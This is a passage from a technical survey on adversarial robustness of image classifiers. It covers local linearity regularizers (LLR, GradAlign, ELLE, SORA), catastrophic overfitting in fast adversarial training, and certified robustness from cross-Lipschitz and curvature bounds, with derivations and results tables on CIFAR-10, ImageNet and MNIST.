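Their Proposition C.2 is this inequality with the error of the quadratic model added to γ. For p_y = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, the first-order change is at most 0.47. Reducing γ a hundredfold reduces this bound only tenfold, so only a very small γ controls the gradient well. The bound is also loose where the model gives the correct class a low probability, and it fails if the logits curve strongly inside the ball.

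The gradient term helped more on ImageNet, the harder dataset. On CIFAR-10, penalizing γ alone gave 49.38% accuracy under the strongest attack tested, and penalizing both terms gave 51.13%. On ImageNet at 4/255, adding the gradient term raised accuracy from 41.30% to 47.00%.

### The LLR algorithm

The training method is the *local linearity regularizer*, or LLR. Its objective for one image is

$$\ell(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon,x)+\mu\,|\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}^{\top}g|$$

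where δ_LLR is the perturbation with the largest linearity error found, and λ and μ are weights that the trainer chooses. One training step goes as follows:

1. The trainer computes the loss and the input gradient g at the clean images.
2. It draws a starting perturbation δ at random from the box. At δ = 0 the error and its slope are both zero, so a search from there would not move.
3. It takes M gradient steps that increase E(δ), returning δ to the box after each. The slope of E in δ is the difference between the input gradients at x + δ and at x, with a sign that depends on whether the true loss is above or below the prediction.
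4. It evaluates the objective at the final δ and updates the weights, using double backpropagation because g depends on them.

Like adversarial training, LLR runs an inner maximization, but it searches for the point where the loss departs furthest from its linear prediction rather than the point where the loss is highest.

The LLR objective also differs slightly from the bound in Proposition 4.1. The bound requires the maximum of the first-order term, ε‖g‖₁, but LLR penalizes that term only at δ_LLR. If δ_LLR is nearly perpendicular to g, the penalized term is close to zero however large g is.

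Each inner step takes two passes, like a PGD step. Counting double backpropagation as Etmann does, an LLR training step with M inner steps takes about 2M + 6 passes, against 2k + 2 for adversarial training with k steps. This gives about 10 passes for M = 2 and 26 for M = 10, compared with 22 for ten-step adversarial training. Qin and colleagues used 10 and 15 inner steps on CIFAR-10 and only 2 on ImageNet at 4/255, so LLR can save computation per training step only in the ImageNet runs.

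They increased ε gradually from zero over the first 15 epochs on CIFAR-10 and the first 20 on ImageNet, and chose λ and μ by a sweep. All networks used softplus activations because the method assumes a smooth loss.

### LLR results from 2019

The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a WideResNet-40-8. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that keeps the model's predictions on clean and attacked images close together. The strongest attack, described in the previous section, targets every wrong class in turn.

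| Training | Clean | 20-step FGSM | Strong attack, no fixed target | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27 | 57.94 | 55.26 | 49.79 |
| TRADES | 88.11 | 53.03 | 51.65 | 50.53 |
| LLR | 86.28 | 56.44 | 54.95 | 52.81 |

Adversarial training leads under the two weaker attacks, and LLR leads by three points under the strongest. A loss that is close to linear should show a smaller drop from weak to strong attacks, since a weak attack already finds nearly the worst point. LLR's lead over TRADES is less certain. The published TRADES model, a WideResNet-34-10, had 52.58% accuracy under the strongest attack, only 0.23 points less than LLR, and Qin and colleagues claim only to match the state of the art on CIFAR-10. Their own TRADES models did worse than the published one.

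On ImageNet they trained ResNet-152s and attacked the first 1,000 test images:

| Attack size | Training | Inner steps | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Adversarial training | 30 | 69.20 | 39.70 |
| 4/255 | Adversarial training with denoising layers | 30 | 69.70 | 38.90 |
| 4/255 | LLR | 2 | 72.70 | 47.00 |
| 16/255 | Adversarial training | 30 | 64.10 | 6.30 |
| 16/255 | Adversarial training with denoising layers | 30 | 66.80 | 7.50 |
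| 16/255 | LLR | 10 | 51.20 | 6.10 |

At 4/255, LLR's robust accuracy is 7.3 points higher than adversarial training's, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on 128 Google TPU chips. The evaluation used an untargeted attack because targeting each of the 1,000 classes separately would have taken days. On CIFAR-10, leaving out targeted attacks favoured adversarial training, so the omission probably doesn't explain LLR's lead.

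The fivefold saving comes from comparing LLR with 2 steps to adversarial training with 30, which would be a sixfold saving by the pass counts above. The baseline may not have needed 30 steps. In the LLR paper's CIFAR-10 tests, adversarial training reached 45.91% accuracy under the strongest attack with 4 steps and 46.14% with 16. If 4 steps were also enough on ImageNet, adversarial training would take 10 passes, the same as LLR. The three-step ImageNet training of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that a short attack can work there, though they used a different network and recipe.

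At a perturbation size of 16/255, none of the methods is useful, and LLR's clean accuracy is also 13 points lower than adversarial training's. Qin and colleagues suspect that this perturbation is too large, since some attacked images visibly contained parts of other objects.

They then tested how few inner steps each method needed on CIFAR-10. For this test, LLR used only the linearity error (μ = 0).

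| Inner steps | Adversarial training: clean (%) | Robust (%) | LLR: clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.45 | 0.00 | 93.03 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 76.63 | 0.00 | 90.46 | 44.50 |

With two steps, LLR reached about the same values of γ on test images as adversarial training with 20 steps. The zero result for two-step adversarial training does not hold in general. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) successfully trained a two-step PGD model at the same attack size, using a shorter schedule and a step of half the radius, and reported better robustness than two-step LLR. The test therefore shows that LLR is less fragile than adversarial training under one recipe, but not that two steps are too few for adversarial training.

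### Catastrophic overfitting

The collapse in these runs is what Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting in one-step training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked it in a ResNet-18 trained on FGSM examples at 8/255. Around epoch 23, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% within one epoch, while FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the FGSM loss.

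They also measured *gradient alignment*, the average cosine between the input gradients at an image and at a random point in the box around it. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the same epoch, so the gradients at nearby points became almost perpendicular.

As long as the loss is linear inside the box, FGSM finds the worst corner, and one-step training minimizes the true robust loss. If the loss bends, training can lower it at the FGSM corner without lowering it between the input and that corner, and a network can easily do this by bending the loss further. Each update makes the next FGSM example less useful, which would explain why the failure is so sudden.

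Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, show the resulting shape by attacking a collapsed network with FGSM at many perturbation sizes. The network, trained at 8/255, had high accuracy at 6/255 but much lower accuracy at 2/255. They call this *epsilon overfitting* because the network resists only particular sizes.

A single filter can cause catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, trained with perturbations of up to 10/255. One filter had turned into a Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, and its weights had grown large. Small random changes to the image switched many of its ReLUs on, which changed the input gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify a responsible filter in deep networks.

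Random starts help FGSM training less than they seemed to. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random starts of Wong and colleagues only raise the largest attack size at which FGSM training works from 6/255 to 9/255, and robust accuracy collapses to zero at 10/255. They argue that random starts help mainly by shortening the average perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. At ε = 8/255 with the recommended step, the average length matches that of a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. Training with that smaller step and no randomness gave 45.35% accuracy under 50-step PGD, against 45.60% with random starts, both with early stopping.

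### GradAlign

If curvature misleads FGSM, a penalty can try to prevent the curvature from forming. Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose *GradAlign*, which trains on FGSM examples and adds

$$\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x),\,\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta)\big)\Big)$$

where η is a random point in the box. The penalty is zero if the two gradients point the same way and one if they are perpendicular. It needs no inner search, but it does need double backpropagation, and it made training about three times as slow as plain FGSM training.

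GradAlign ignores the length of the gradient, so it could not replace adversarial training. For the logistic model, every input gradient is a multiple of the weight vector, so the penalty is zero for both sets of weights in the table above, although γ is 0.257 for one and 2.522 for the other. FGSM finds the worst point whenever each input derivative keeps its sign throughout the box, as it does in both cases, because the loss then rises steadily towards the chosen corner. GradAlign keeps the attack accurate, and the loss on the attacked images trains the model to resist it.

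LLR's objective does not include the loss on attacked images, so its penalty must keep the loss both close to linear and gently sloped. Andriushchenko and Flammarion likewise describe LLR and CURE, the curvature penalty of the previous section, as alternatives to adversarial training, and their own penalty as a way to improve it.

The GradAlign experiments covered perturbation sizes ε from 1/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and from 1/255 to 12/255 on SVHN. All methods did about equally well up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN. Beyond that, plain FGSM, FGSM with random starts, and even two-step PGD each collapsed at some ε, but GradAlign did not. It also did not collapse in additional runs at 24/255 and 32/255, or in runs of 200 epochs. λ was selected on the test sets, which is a weakness. The best λ also varied widely, from 0.2 on CIFAR-10 to 2.5 on SVHN at the same ε.

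In the GradAlign experiments on ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so GradAlign had no collapse to prevent. This may be because the training schedule was short. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later saw one-step training collapse at 4/255 on a Swin Transformer, but only after epoch 43.

Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, compared GradAlign with other methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their method, SEAT, adds the local linearity error itself, with a weight of 0.5, to the loss on one-step examples. The attack step is also designed to increase this error. A second version adds *flooding*, which keeps the training loss from falling below a set level.

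| Training | Clean (%) | 50-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Minutes per epoch | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 80 |
| FGSM with random starts | 78.0 | 45.1 | 41.5 | 1.3 | 30 |
| GradAlign | 79.5 | 46.8 | 44.1 | 3.3 | 30 |
| SEAT | 79.4 | 49.6 | 44.3 | 1.5 | 30 |
| SEAT with flooding | 78.9 | 50.9 | 45.8 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Seven-step PGD training | 78.0 | 43.9 | 43.4 | 5.4 | 100 |
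| TRADES, ten steps | 81.0 | 49.0 | 46.4 | 13.2 | 100 |

Li and Yu claim that SEAT matches ten-step training at 3% of the computation. The 3% figure is correct for total training time compared with TRADES, but a large part of the saving comes from training for 30 epochs instead of 100. Per epoch, SEAT takes 11% as long. It does better under PGD but slightly worse under AutoAttack. GradAlign gains 2.6 points of AutoAttack accuracy over random starts but takes two and a half times as long.

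*Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) reports experiments on a simple network in which high local linearity appeared sufficient but not necessary to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

### ELLE

Double backpropagation accounts for most of what GradAlign adds to training time. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, avoid it by testing linearity with loss values alone. If a function is linear, its value at a point between two others is the matching weighted average of its values at those two. Their penalty, *ELLE*, draws two random points x_a and x_b from the box and a random number t between 0 and 1, and forms x_c = (1 − t)x_a + t·x_b. It then adds λ times

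$$\big(\ell(x_c)-(1-t)\,\ell(x_a)-t\,\ell(x_b)\big)^2$$

to the loss on the FGSM example.

The link to curvature comes from expanding the loss around x_c. With v = x_b − x_a, the two outer points lie at −t·v and (1 − t)·v from x_c. The weighted first-order terms are −t(1 − t) and t(1 − t) times the same slope, so they cancel. The second-order terms add up to

$$\tfrac12\,t(1-t)\;v^{\top}Hv$$

where H is the input Hessian. ELLE therefore penalizes the squared curvature along a random direction, without computing any second derivative. Like the finite differences described earlier, it can also detect the kinks of a ReLU network.

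ELLE probably needs a large weight λ partly because random directions pick up little of the curvature. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use λ = 5,000 in the CIFAR-10 run that illustrates the method. The ELLE-A variant starts with λ = 0, raises it to its maximum whenever the linearity error rises more than two standard deviations above its past average, and then lets it decay.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent:

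| Training | 8/255: clean | 8/255: AutoAttack | 16/255: clean | 16/255: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR | 75.02 | 42.18 | 42.81 | 16.92 |
| CURE | 77.74 | 43.60 | 52.49 | 18.25 |
| GradAlign | 80.50 | 44.66 | 44.35 | 17.46 |
| ELLE | 80.13 | 42.78 | 59.73 | 18.28 |
| ELLE-A | 79.81 | 44.32 | 59.21 | 18.03 |
| Ten-step PGD training | 79.11 | 46.95 | 59.64 | 24.77 |

ELLE's advantage over GradAlign is stability at 16/255, where GradAlign's clean accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points and ELLE's with 0.2. Their robust accuracy is similar. At 8/255, ELLE-A and GradAlign are within half a point of each other, and both are more than two points below ten-step training. At 16/255, the five linearity methods are within 1.4 points of each other, and all are more than six points below ten-step training.

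LLR is the weakest method at both sizes, although it led in 2019. The comparison treats it as a one-step method, and LLR with a single inner step had already failed in Qin and colleagues' test. The result is therefore not evidence about LLR with ten or more steps.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that ELLE takes less than half the time of the earlier linearity methods, a larger saving than one would expect from pass counts. FGSM training takes four passes, and ELLE adds three forward and three backward passes for a total of ten, or 2.5 times as many, while GradAlign's measured slowdown was a factor of three. Much of the difference probably comes from how software runs the two methods, since ELLE's extra images can go through the network together in one larger batch.

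The penalty can also help other one-step methods. N-FGSM, which adds noise of up to twice ε before the attack step, reached 21.18% accuracy under AutoAttack at 12/255 without ELLE and 26.35% with it. N-FGSM also collapsed at large attack sizes or in long training runs, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues call *delayed* catastrophic overfitting. A method that is stable for 30 epochs may fail in 200, and one that is stable at 8/255 may fail at a larger size, so a stability result applies only to the schedule and attack size tested.

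### SORA

The most recent work in this line measures linearity but doesn't penalize it. Teymourian and colleagues point out that FGSM training already computes one input gradient to build the attack, and that the backward pass for the weight update produces a second if it continues to the image. The cosine between the two gradients, which they call *PertAlign*, falls when the loss starts to curve, and it takes almost no extra computation. In one CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign and GradAlign's measure both began to drop about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly diverged from accuracy under FGSM. ELLE's measure changed later than the other two.

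Their training method, SORA, uses the same two gradients to choose the attack's step size. Let p be the vector of signs of the first gradient g, and g′ the gradient at the attacked point. The ratio pᵀg′/‖g‖₁ compares the slope of the loss at the end of the step with the slope at its start. If the loss is quadratic along p, the slope changes at a constant rate, and after a step of size α the loss peaks at

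$$\alpha^{*}=\frac{\alpha}{1-p^{\top}g'/\|g\|_1}$$

If the slope has halved, for example, the peak lies at 2α. If it has reversed but is equally steep, the peak lies at α/2. If the slope has not fallen, SORA takes the largest step allowed, 2ε.

In practice, SORA replaces α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and uses a running average of the ratio from earlier batches, so it doesn't need a second attack on the current batch. With ε = 8/255, α* shrinks only when the average ratio falls below about 0.68. Each colour value gets its own random step between zero and α*. On CIFAR-10, α* stayed at its maximum almost throughout training, but on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, it changed constantly.

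Teymourian and colleagues compared SORA with 15 baselines on six datasets, using one set of hyperparameters per method. They report that SORA matches or beats the best fast method everywhere. In the results for a PreActResNet-18 at 8/255, the differences are largest on the less familiar datasets. AAER is a regularizer that targets attacked images whose loss is lower than the clean image's.

| Training | PathMNIST: clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | ImageNet-100: clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
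|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54 | 0.42 | 15.98 | 0.00 |
| N-FGSM | 74.86 | 1.90 | 49.38 | 15.52 |
| AAER | 81.43 | 1.89 | 48.26 | 17.18 |
| SORA | 84.88 | 35.54 | 57.26 | 18.56 |

ELLE was among the few earlier methods that stayed robust on the medical datasets, but it took substantially more time or memory than SORA in the SORA paper's measurements. This is in tension with the ELLE paper's claim of efficiency, though the two papers compare ELLE with different methods. Fixed hyperparameters also put GradAlign at a disadvantage, since its best weight λ differed more than tenfold between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. This could be seen as an unfair test or as a fair criticism of a method meant to save computation, because each search for λ requires training the network several more times.

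Teymourian and colleagues attribute part of the gain to varied step sizes, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion had argued that randomness matters little in itself. The ablation on PathMNIST supports Andriushchenko and Flammarion. Removing the random steps lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the adaptive step size lowered it to 17.23%.

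## Certificates from cross-Lipschitz and curvature bounds

A *certificate* is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the prediction at a given image. None of the penalties described so far supplies one, because each acts at a limited number of points: the training image, a random neighbour, or the worst point that a short search finds. The attacker can choose any point in the ball of allowed perturbations, so the proof needs an upper limit on how steep the network is anywhere in that ball. Sampling and searching may miss the steepest point, so the limit has to be derived from the network's weights.

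*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no perturbation within the stated radius changes the label. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, since a better proof might cover more images, whereas accuracy under an attack is an upper bound.

### The margin divided by the steepest slope nearby

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave what they describe as the first formal guarantee for individual inputs. Suppose the network assigns image x to class y, and let c be any other class. The margin over c is z_y(x) − z_c(x), the difference between the two logits. For an attack limited in the l_p norm, let l_q be the dual norm, and let L_c(R) be the largest value of ‖∇z_y − ∇z_c‖_q at any point within distance R of x. Hein and Andriushchenko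 call this the local cross-Lipschitz constant. Their Theorem 2.1 states that the prediction cannot change within the radius

$$\alpha=\max_{R>0}\;\min\left\{R,\;\min_{c\neq y}\frac{z_y(x)-z_c(x)}{L_c(R)}\right\}$$

The proof follows the margin along the straight line from x to x + δ, where δ is no longer than R. Write m for the margin over class c. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$m(x+\delta)=m(x)+\int_0^1\delta^{\top}\nabla m(x+t\delta)\,dt$$

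By Hölder's inequality, δᵀ∇m is at least −‖δ‖_p‖∇m‖_q. Every point on the line lies within distance R of x, where ‖∇m‖_q is at most L_c(R), so the margin after the perturbation is at least m(x) − ‖δ‖_p L_c(R). This is positive when ‖δ‖_p is below m(x)/L_c(R). The same argument applies to every other class, so the prediction cannot change while ‖δ‖_p is below the smallest of these ratios. The gradient bound holds only inside the ball of radius R, so the certified radius is the smaller of R and that ratio. Choosing R to maximize this radius gives the theorem.

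Take an image with a margin of 2 over its only rival class. Suppose that the norm of the gradient difference, or slope, is 1 at the image and can grow by at most 6 per unit of distance. Dividing the margin by the slope at the image gives a radius of 2, but this radius is not guaranteed because the slope may be larger nearby. The certificate divides the margin by the largest possible slope within a distance R of the image, and it holds only up to R. With R = 0.5, the largest slope is 4 and the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5. A smaller R caps the radius at R, and a larger R lowers the ratio, which is already 0.29 at R = 1. The guaranteed radius is therefore 0.5, a quarter of the radius calculated from the slope at the image.

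For a linear classifier, the gradient is constant, so the theorem gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. In the logistic example with w = (2, −1) and x = (1, 1), the margin is 1, so the radius is 1/√5 ≈ 0.447 in l2 and 1/3 in l-infinity. Multiplying the weights by five scales the margin and the slope equally, leaving both radii unchanged. A network therefore cannot increase its radius just by growing more confident, which can lower a loss-gradient penalty, or by shrinking its logits, which can lower a Jacobian penalty.

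### The cross-Lipschitz penalty

To make the guaranteed radius large, training has to raise the margin and lower the slope. The cross-entropy already raises the margin. For the slope, Hein and Andriushchenko add a penalty on the gradient differences at the n training images, taken over all pairs of the C classes:

$$\Omega=\frac{1}{nC^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{l,k=1}^{C}\big\|\nabla z_l(x_i)-\nabla z_k(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

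Expanding the square shows what this measures. For one image, let J_l be the gradient of logit l, which is row l of the Jacobian, and let J̄ be the average of the rows. Then

$$\sum_{l,k}\|J_l-J_k\|^2=2C\sum_l\|J_l\|^2-2\Big\|\sum_l J_l\Big\|^2=2C\sum_l\|J_l-\bar J\|^2$$

So Ω is the average over the images of 2/C times the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian after its mean row is subtracted from each row. For J = diag(3, 1), the mean row is (1.5, 0.5). Subtracting it reduces the squared Frobenius norm from 10 to 5, and since C = 2, Ω is 5.

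Removing the mean discards only changes common to all logits, which do not affect classification. The ordinary Frobenius penalty includes these changes, but if the last layer is linear, subtracting the average row of its weight matrix from each row eliminates them without changing the predictions. The two penalties therefore have the same minimum once their coefficients are matched, although training may approach it along different paths.

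Hein and Andriushchenko compute Ω exactly with automatic differentiation, which slowed the training of a residual network on CIFAR-10 by a factor of ten. The random-projection estimator from the section on Jacobian penalties would need only one extra backward pass here too. If v is a vector of independent standard normal entries with their mean subtracted, the expected value of ‖vJ‖² is the sum of ‖J_l − J̄‖².

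Like the other penalties, Ω acts only at the training images and does not provide a certificate by itself. The certificate comes from a bound on L_c(R) for the trained network.

### Bounding the slope over a neighbourhood

Hein and Andriushchenko bound L_c(R) in l2 for two kinds of model. The first is a network with one hidden layer. Let u_r be the input weights of hidden neuron r and w_{lr} its weight in logit l. The squared norm of the gradient difference at a point x′ is a sum over pairs of neurons,

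$$\sum_{r,s}\beta_{rs}\,\sigma'(u_r^{\top}x')\,\sigma'(u_s^{\top}x'),\qquad \beta_{rs}=(w_{yr}-w_{cr})(w_{ys}-w_{cs})\,u_r^{\top}u_s$$

Only the slopes σ′ depend on x′. Within distance R of x, the weighted sum entering neuron r changes by at most R‖u_r‖₂. If σ′ never decreases, as with softplus, each neuron's smallest and largest slopes occur at the ends of this range. The bound uses the largest slopes for pairs with a positive β and the smallest for pairs with a negative β.

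The single neuron from the section on smooth activations shows how the slope at the image differs from the bound. With softplus at sharpness 10, w = 2, b = −2.1 and x = 1, the weighted sum is −0.1 and the slope in x is 0.54. An attacker who can move x by 0.1 can raise the sum to 0.1, where the slope is 1.46. A penalty at x = 1 acts on the slope of 0.54, but the certificate has to use 1.46. The bound is exact for one neuron. With 1,024 neurons, it covers about a million pairs and overestimates the slope because different neurons reach their extremes at different points of the ball.

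The other kind of model is a kernel classifier, whose output is a weighted sum of similarities between x and each training point. With a Gaussian kernel, the gradient difference is a sum over pairs of training points, and Hein and Andriushchenko bound each pair separately over the ball. The resulting bound is looser. With 60,000 MNIST images, it also takes so much computation that they evaluated the guarantee only for the best setting of each method.

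The technique extends to deeper networks in principle, but computing the bound then requires following almost every path through the network separately, so the computation grows rapidly with depth.

Bounding the slope near each image, instead of over the whole input space, gave much larger guaranteed radii. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant within each class and changes sharply between classes. A global Lipschitz constant reflects only the sharp transitions. For networks with one hidden layer, the table gives the radius guaranteed by the global constant as a fraction of the radius guaranteed by the local one, averaged over test images.

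| Regularizer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 0.21 | 0.17 |

On MNIST, the local bound helps the cross-Lipschitz network most, by a factor of nearly five. This fits the argument, since a penalty at the data makes the network flat there but does not stop it from being steep elsewhere.

### Guaranteed distances and distances found by attack

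For each test image, Hein and Andriushchenko compare the guaranteed l2 radius with the size of an adversarial example they found. The true distance to the decision boundary lies between the two. Their attack replaces the network with its linear approximation at the image, solves for the smallest perturbation that keeps all pixels between 0 and 1, and uses a binary search to land on the boundary. They plot averages for networks with 1,024 hidden units and for a 32-layer residual network. The table compares the cross-Lipschitz penalty with weight decay and dropout.

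| Data and model | Accuracy | Guaranteed radius | Distance found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | similar or better | larger | larger |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | good with data augmentation | no clear gain | larger with data augmentation |
| German traffic signs (43 classes), one hidden layer | dropout clearly better | slightly larger than with dropout | larger than with weight decay, similar to dropout |
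| CIFAR-10, residual network | slightly worse | not available | two to three times larger |

On one MNIST image of a 1, the attack needed a perturbation of 1.2 against the network with weight decay, 1.1 against the one with dropout and 2.6 against the cross-Lipschitz network. The altered image still looked like a 1 in the first two cases. In the third, it looked like something between a 1 and an 8, so the network's prediction of 8 was defensible.

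Hein and Andriushchenko say that, for the small networks, the guaranteed distances are not too far from those found by attacks. Adding adversarial training to the penalty increased both distances on MNIST, while rotating and cropping the training images did not make the networks more robust. The kernel classifier trained with the penalty was more accurate than one trained with the standard kernel regularizer and took larger perturbations to fool. Its guarantees were weaker than those of the neural networks, probably because its bound was looser.

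The result for the residual network is much weaker evidence because it has no lower bound. The claimed two- to threefold gain depends entirely on an attack that follows a linear approximation, and a stronger attack might have found closer adversarial examples. Hein and Andriushchenko name tight lower bounds for deep networks as the main open problem.

### From a slope bound to a curvature bound

The theorem is pessimistic, and a bound on curvature can tighten it. In the example with margin 2, the theorem assumes a slope of 4 all the way from the image to a distance of 0.5, which would reduce the margin by 2. But the slope starts at 1 and reaches 4 only at that distance, so the margin can fall by at most 1.25.

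Let G be the norm of the gradient difference at x and K a limit on how fast that gradient can change anywhere. After a perturbation of length r, the margin is at least m − Gr − Kr²/2. Setting this to zero gives the guaranteed radius, which Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, state in closed form:

$$r=\frac{\sqrt{G^2+2Km}-G}{K}$$

With m = 2, G = 1 and K = 6, the radius is 0.67 instead of 0.5. The formula matches the lower bound that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived for a quadratic loss. Here it gives a certificate because K bounds the curvature at every input, whereas their formula used the curvature at x alone.

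A curvature certificate can be smaller than one based only on a slope bound. If the slope never exceeds L anywhere, the simplest certificate is m/L. Substituting this radius into Entesari and colleagues' condition shows that the curvature certificate is at least as large when K is no more than 2L(L − G)/m. With L = 4, the threshold in the example is K = 12, where both certificates equal 0.5. With a looser curvature bound, the curvature certificate is smaller than m/L.

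### Finding the nearest fooling input by convex optimization

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, use a curvature bound to search for the fooling input itself. Let f be the correct logit minus the logit of a target class. The nearest fooling input in l2 minimizes ½‖x′ − x‖² subject to f(x′) = 0. This problem is hard because f is not convex. Their method gives the condition a price η and minimizes

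$$\tfrac12\|x'-x\|^2+\eta f(x')$$

without any constraint. For every η, the minimum is a lower bound on the original problem, so the best bound comes from maximizing over η. This is the *Lagrangian dual* of the original problem.

A curvature bound can make the inner minimization convex, so that gradient descent can find the global minimum. The Hessian of the expression being minimized is the identity matrix plus η times the Hessian of f. If all eigenvalues of the Hessian of f lie between −K and K at every input, this sum has no negative eigenvalues when 0 ≤ η ≤ 1/K.

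If f is exactly zero at the point produced by the best η, that point lies on the decision boundary. Its distance from x equals the lower bound, so no fooling input can be closer. Checking this takes one evaluation of f. If f is still positive at the largest permitted η, the point's distance from x is still a valid guaranteed radius, but the boundary may lie further out.

The check succeeds less often when K is larger. At the minimum, x′ − x equals −η∇f(x′), so the search can move at most ‖∇f(x′)‖/K from the image, which is 0.67 for a slope of 4 and K = 6. If K is 100 times too large, this limit is 100 times smaller. If the search reaches the boundary, it gives the exact distance, which the closed formula can never exceed. If it stops early, the distance covered can be smaller than the formula's radius for the same K. For a linear f with margin 2 and slope 1, and with K = 6, the search stops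 after 0.17, while the formula gives 0.67. The search also takes more computation than the formula because it solves an optimization problem for each image.

The same idea solves the attacker's problem inside a ball of fixed radius ρ. If the solution of the convex problem lies exactly ρ from the input, it is provably the worst perturbation in the ball. PGD does not guarantee that the points it finds are the worst.

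### Bounding and penalizing the curvature

Singla and Feizi write the Hessian of a logit as a sum over hidden layers. Each term multiplies the second derivative σ″ of the layer's activations, the influence of its neurons on the output, and two copies of the layer's Jacobian with respect to the input. For deep networks, they replace each factor with an upper bound, using products of weight-matrix norms for the Jacobian, so the resulting curvature bound depends only on the weights and the pair of classes. For two-layer networks, they get a tighter bound, with separate limits for the largest and smallest eigenvalues.

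This is why the method needs a twice-differentiable activation with a bounded σ″. The maximum of σ″ is 0.25 for standard softplus and 2.5 for the version with sharpness 10 that Hein and Andriushchenko used. As the sharpness grows and softplus approaches ReLU, the curvature bound grows without limit. Singla and Feizi devised a separate quadratic lower bound for ReLU networks, but only for those with two layers.

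Training adds the penalty γK to the cross-entropy. The penalty needs no input gradient because K is a function of the weights. The power method computes the matrix norms, and one iteration per update is enough because the weights change little between updates. Singla and Feizi also combine the penalty with adversarial training on the perturbations from their convex attack, and call the combination curvature-based robust training (CRT).

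The table gives certified accuracy (%) at an l2 radius of 0.5 for MNIST networks with sigmoid activations and 1,024 neurons per layer.

| Layers | Ordinary training | Penalty, γ = 0.01 | CRT, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.17 | 83.53 | 95.59 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 88.33 | 94.99 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 89.61 | 93.41 |

The penalty lowered clean accuracy by at most one point. It works on clean images alone, though adding the attack raises certified accuracy by 4 to 12 points. Without the penalty, the average certified radius fell from 0.485 for two-layer networks to 0.0045 for four-layer ones, whereas the four-layer average with it was 1.05.

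The check for an exact answer also succeeded far more often after training with the penalty, this time with γ between 0.03 and 0.07. On two-, three- and four-layer networks, the method found the provably nearest adversarial example for 44.17%, 22.59% and 19.53% of MNIST test images, compared with 2.24%, 0.12% and 0.01% after ordinary training. With the penalty, it also found the provably worst perturbation of size 0.5 for every image, though clean accuracy on the four-layer network fell from 98.22% to 95.24%.

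At a larger radius of 1.58, Singla and Feizi compared CRT with two earlier certified defences, COAP and CROWN-IBP, which bound every neuron's value over all permitted inputs. The table gives accuracy in percent on MNIST, and each row shows the better certified result of the two defences.

| Layers | CRT: clean | CRT: certified | Best earlier defence: clean | Best earlier defence: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
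| 2 | 98.68 | 69.79 | 89.49 | 44.96 |
| 3 | 97.43 | 57.78 | 87.77 | 44.74 |
| 4 | 95.60 | 53.19 | 90.17 | 44.66 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the lead in certified accuracy was smaller, between 1.5 and 6 points. The lead on MNIST also shrank with depth, from 25 points to 9.

These certified accuracies may be somewhat too high because, unless they state otherwise, Singla and Feizi certify each image only against the class with the second-highest logit. A full guarantee has to cover every class, as Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem does, because the decision boundary with a lower-logit class can be closer to the image if the gap between the logits shrinks faster toward that boundary.

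The curvature bound is loose in deep networks. Singla and Feizi compared it with the largest curvature they measured on test images. The gap widened with depth after ordinary training and narrowed considerably after training with the penalty. Networks they trained on PGD examples without the penalty also had high curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found that adversarial training lowers curvature, but they measured the average curvature of the loss across images, while Singla and Feizi measured the maximum curvature of a logit difference across images.

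Limiting the bound to a region around each image helped less than it had for Hein and Andriushchenko. It raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.58 for an ordinary two-layer network, but only from 1.57 to 1.60 after CRT with γ = 0.01. A direct extension of the method to deeper networks gave no significant gain.

### Adding up curvature layer by layer

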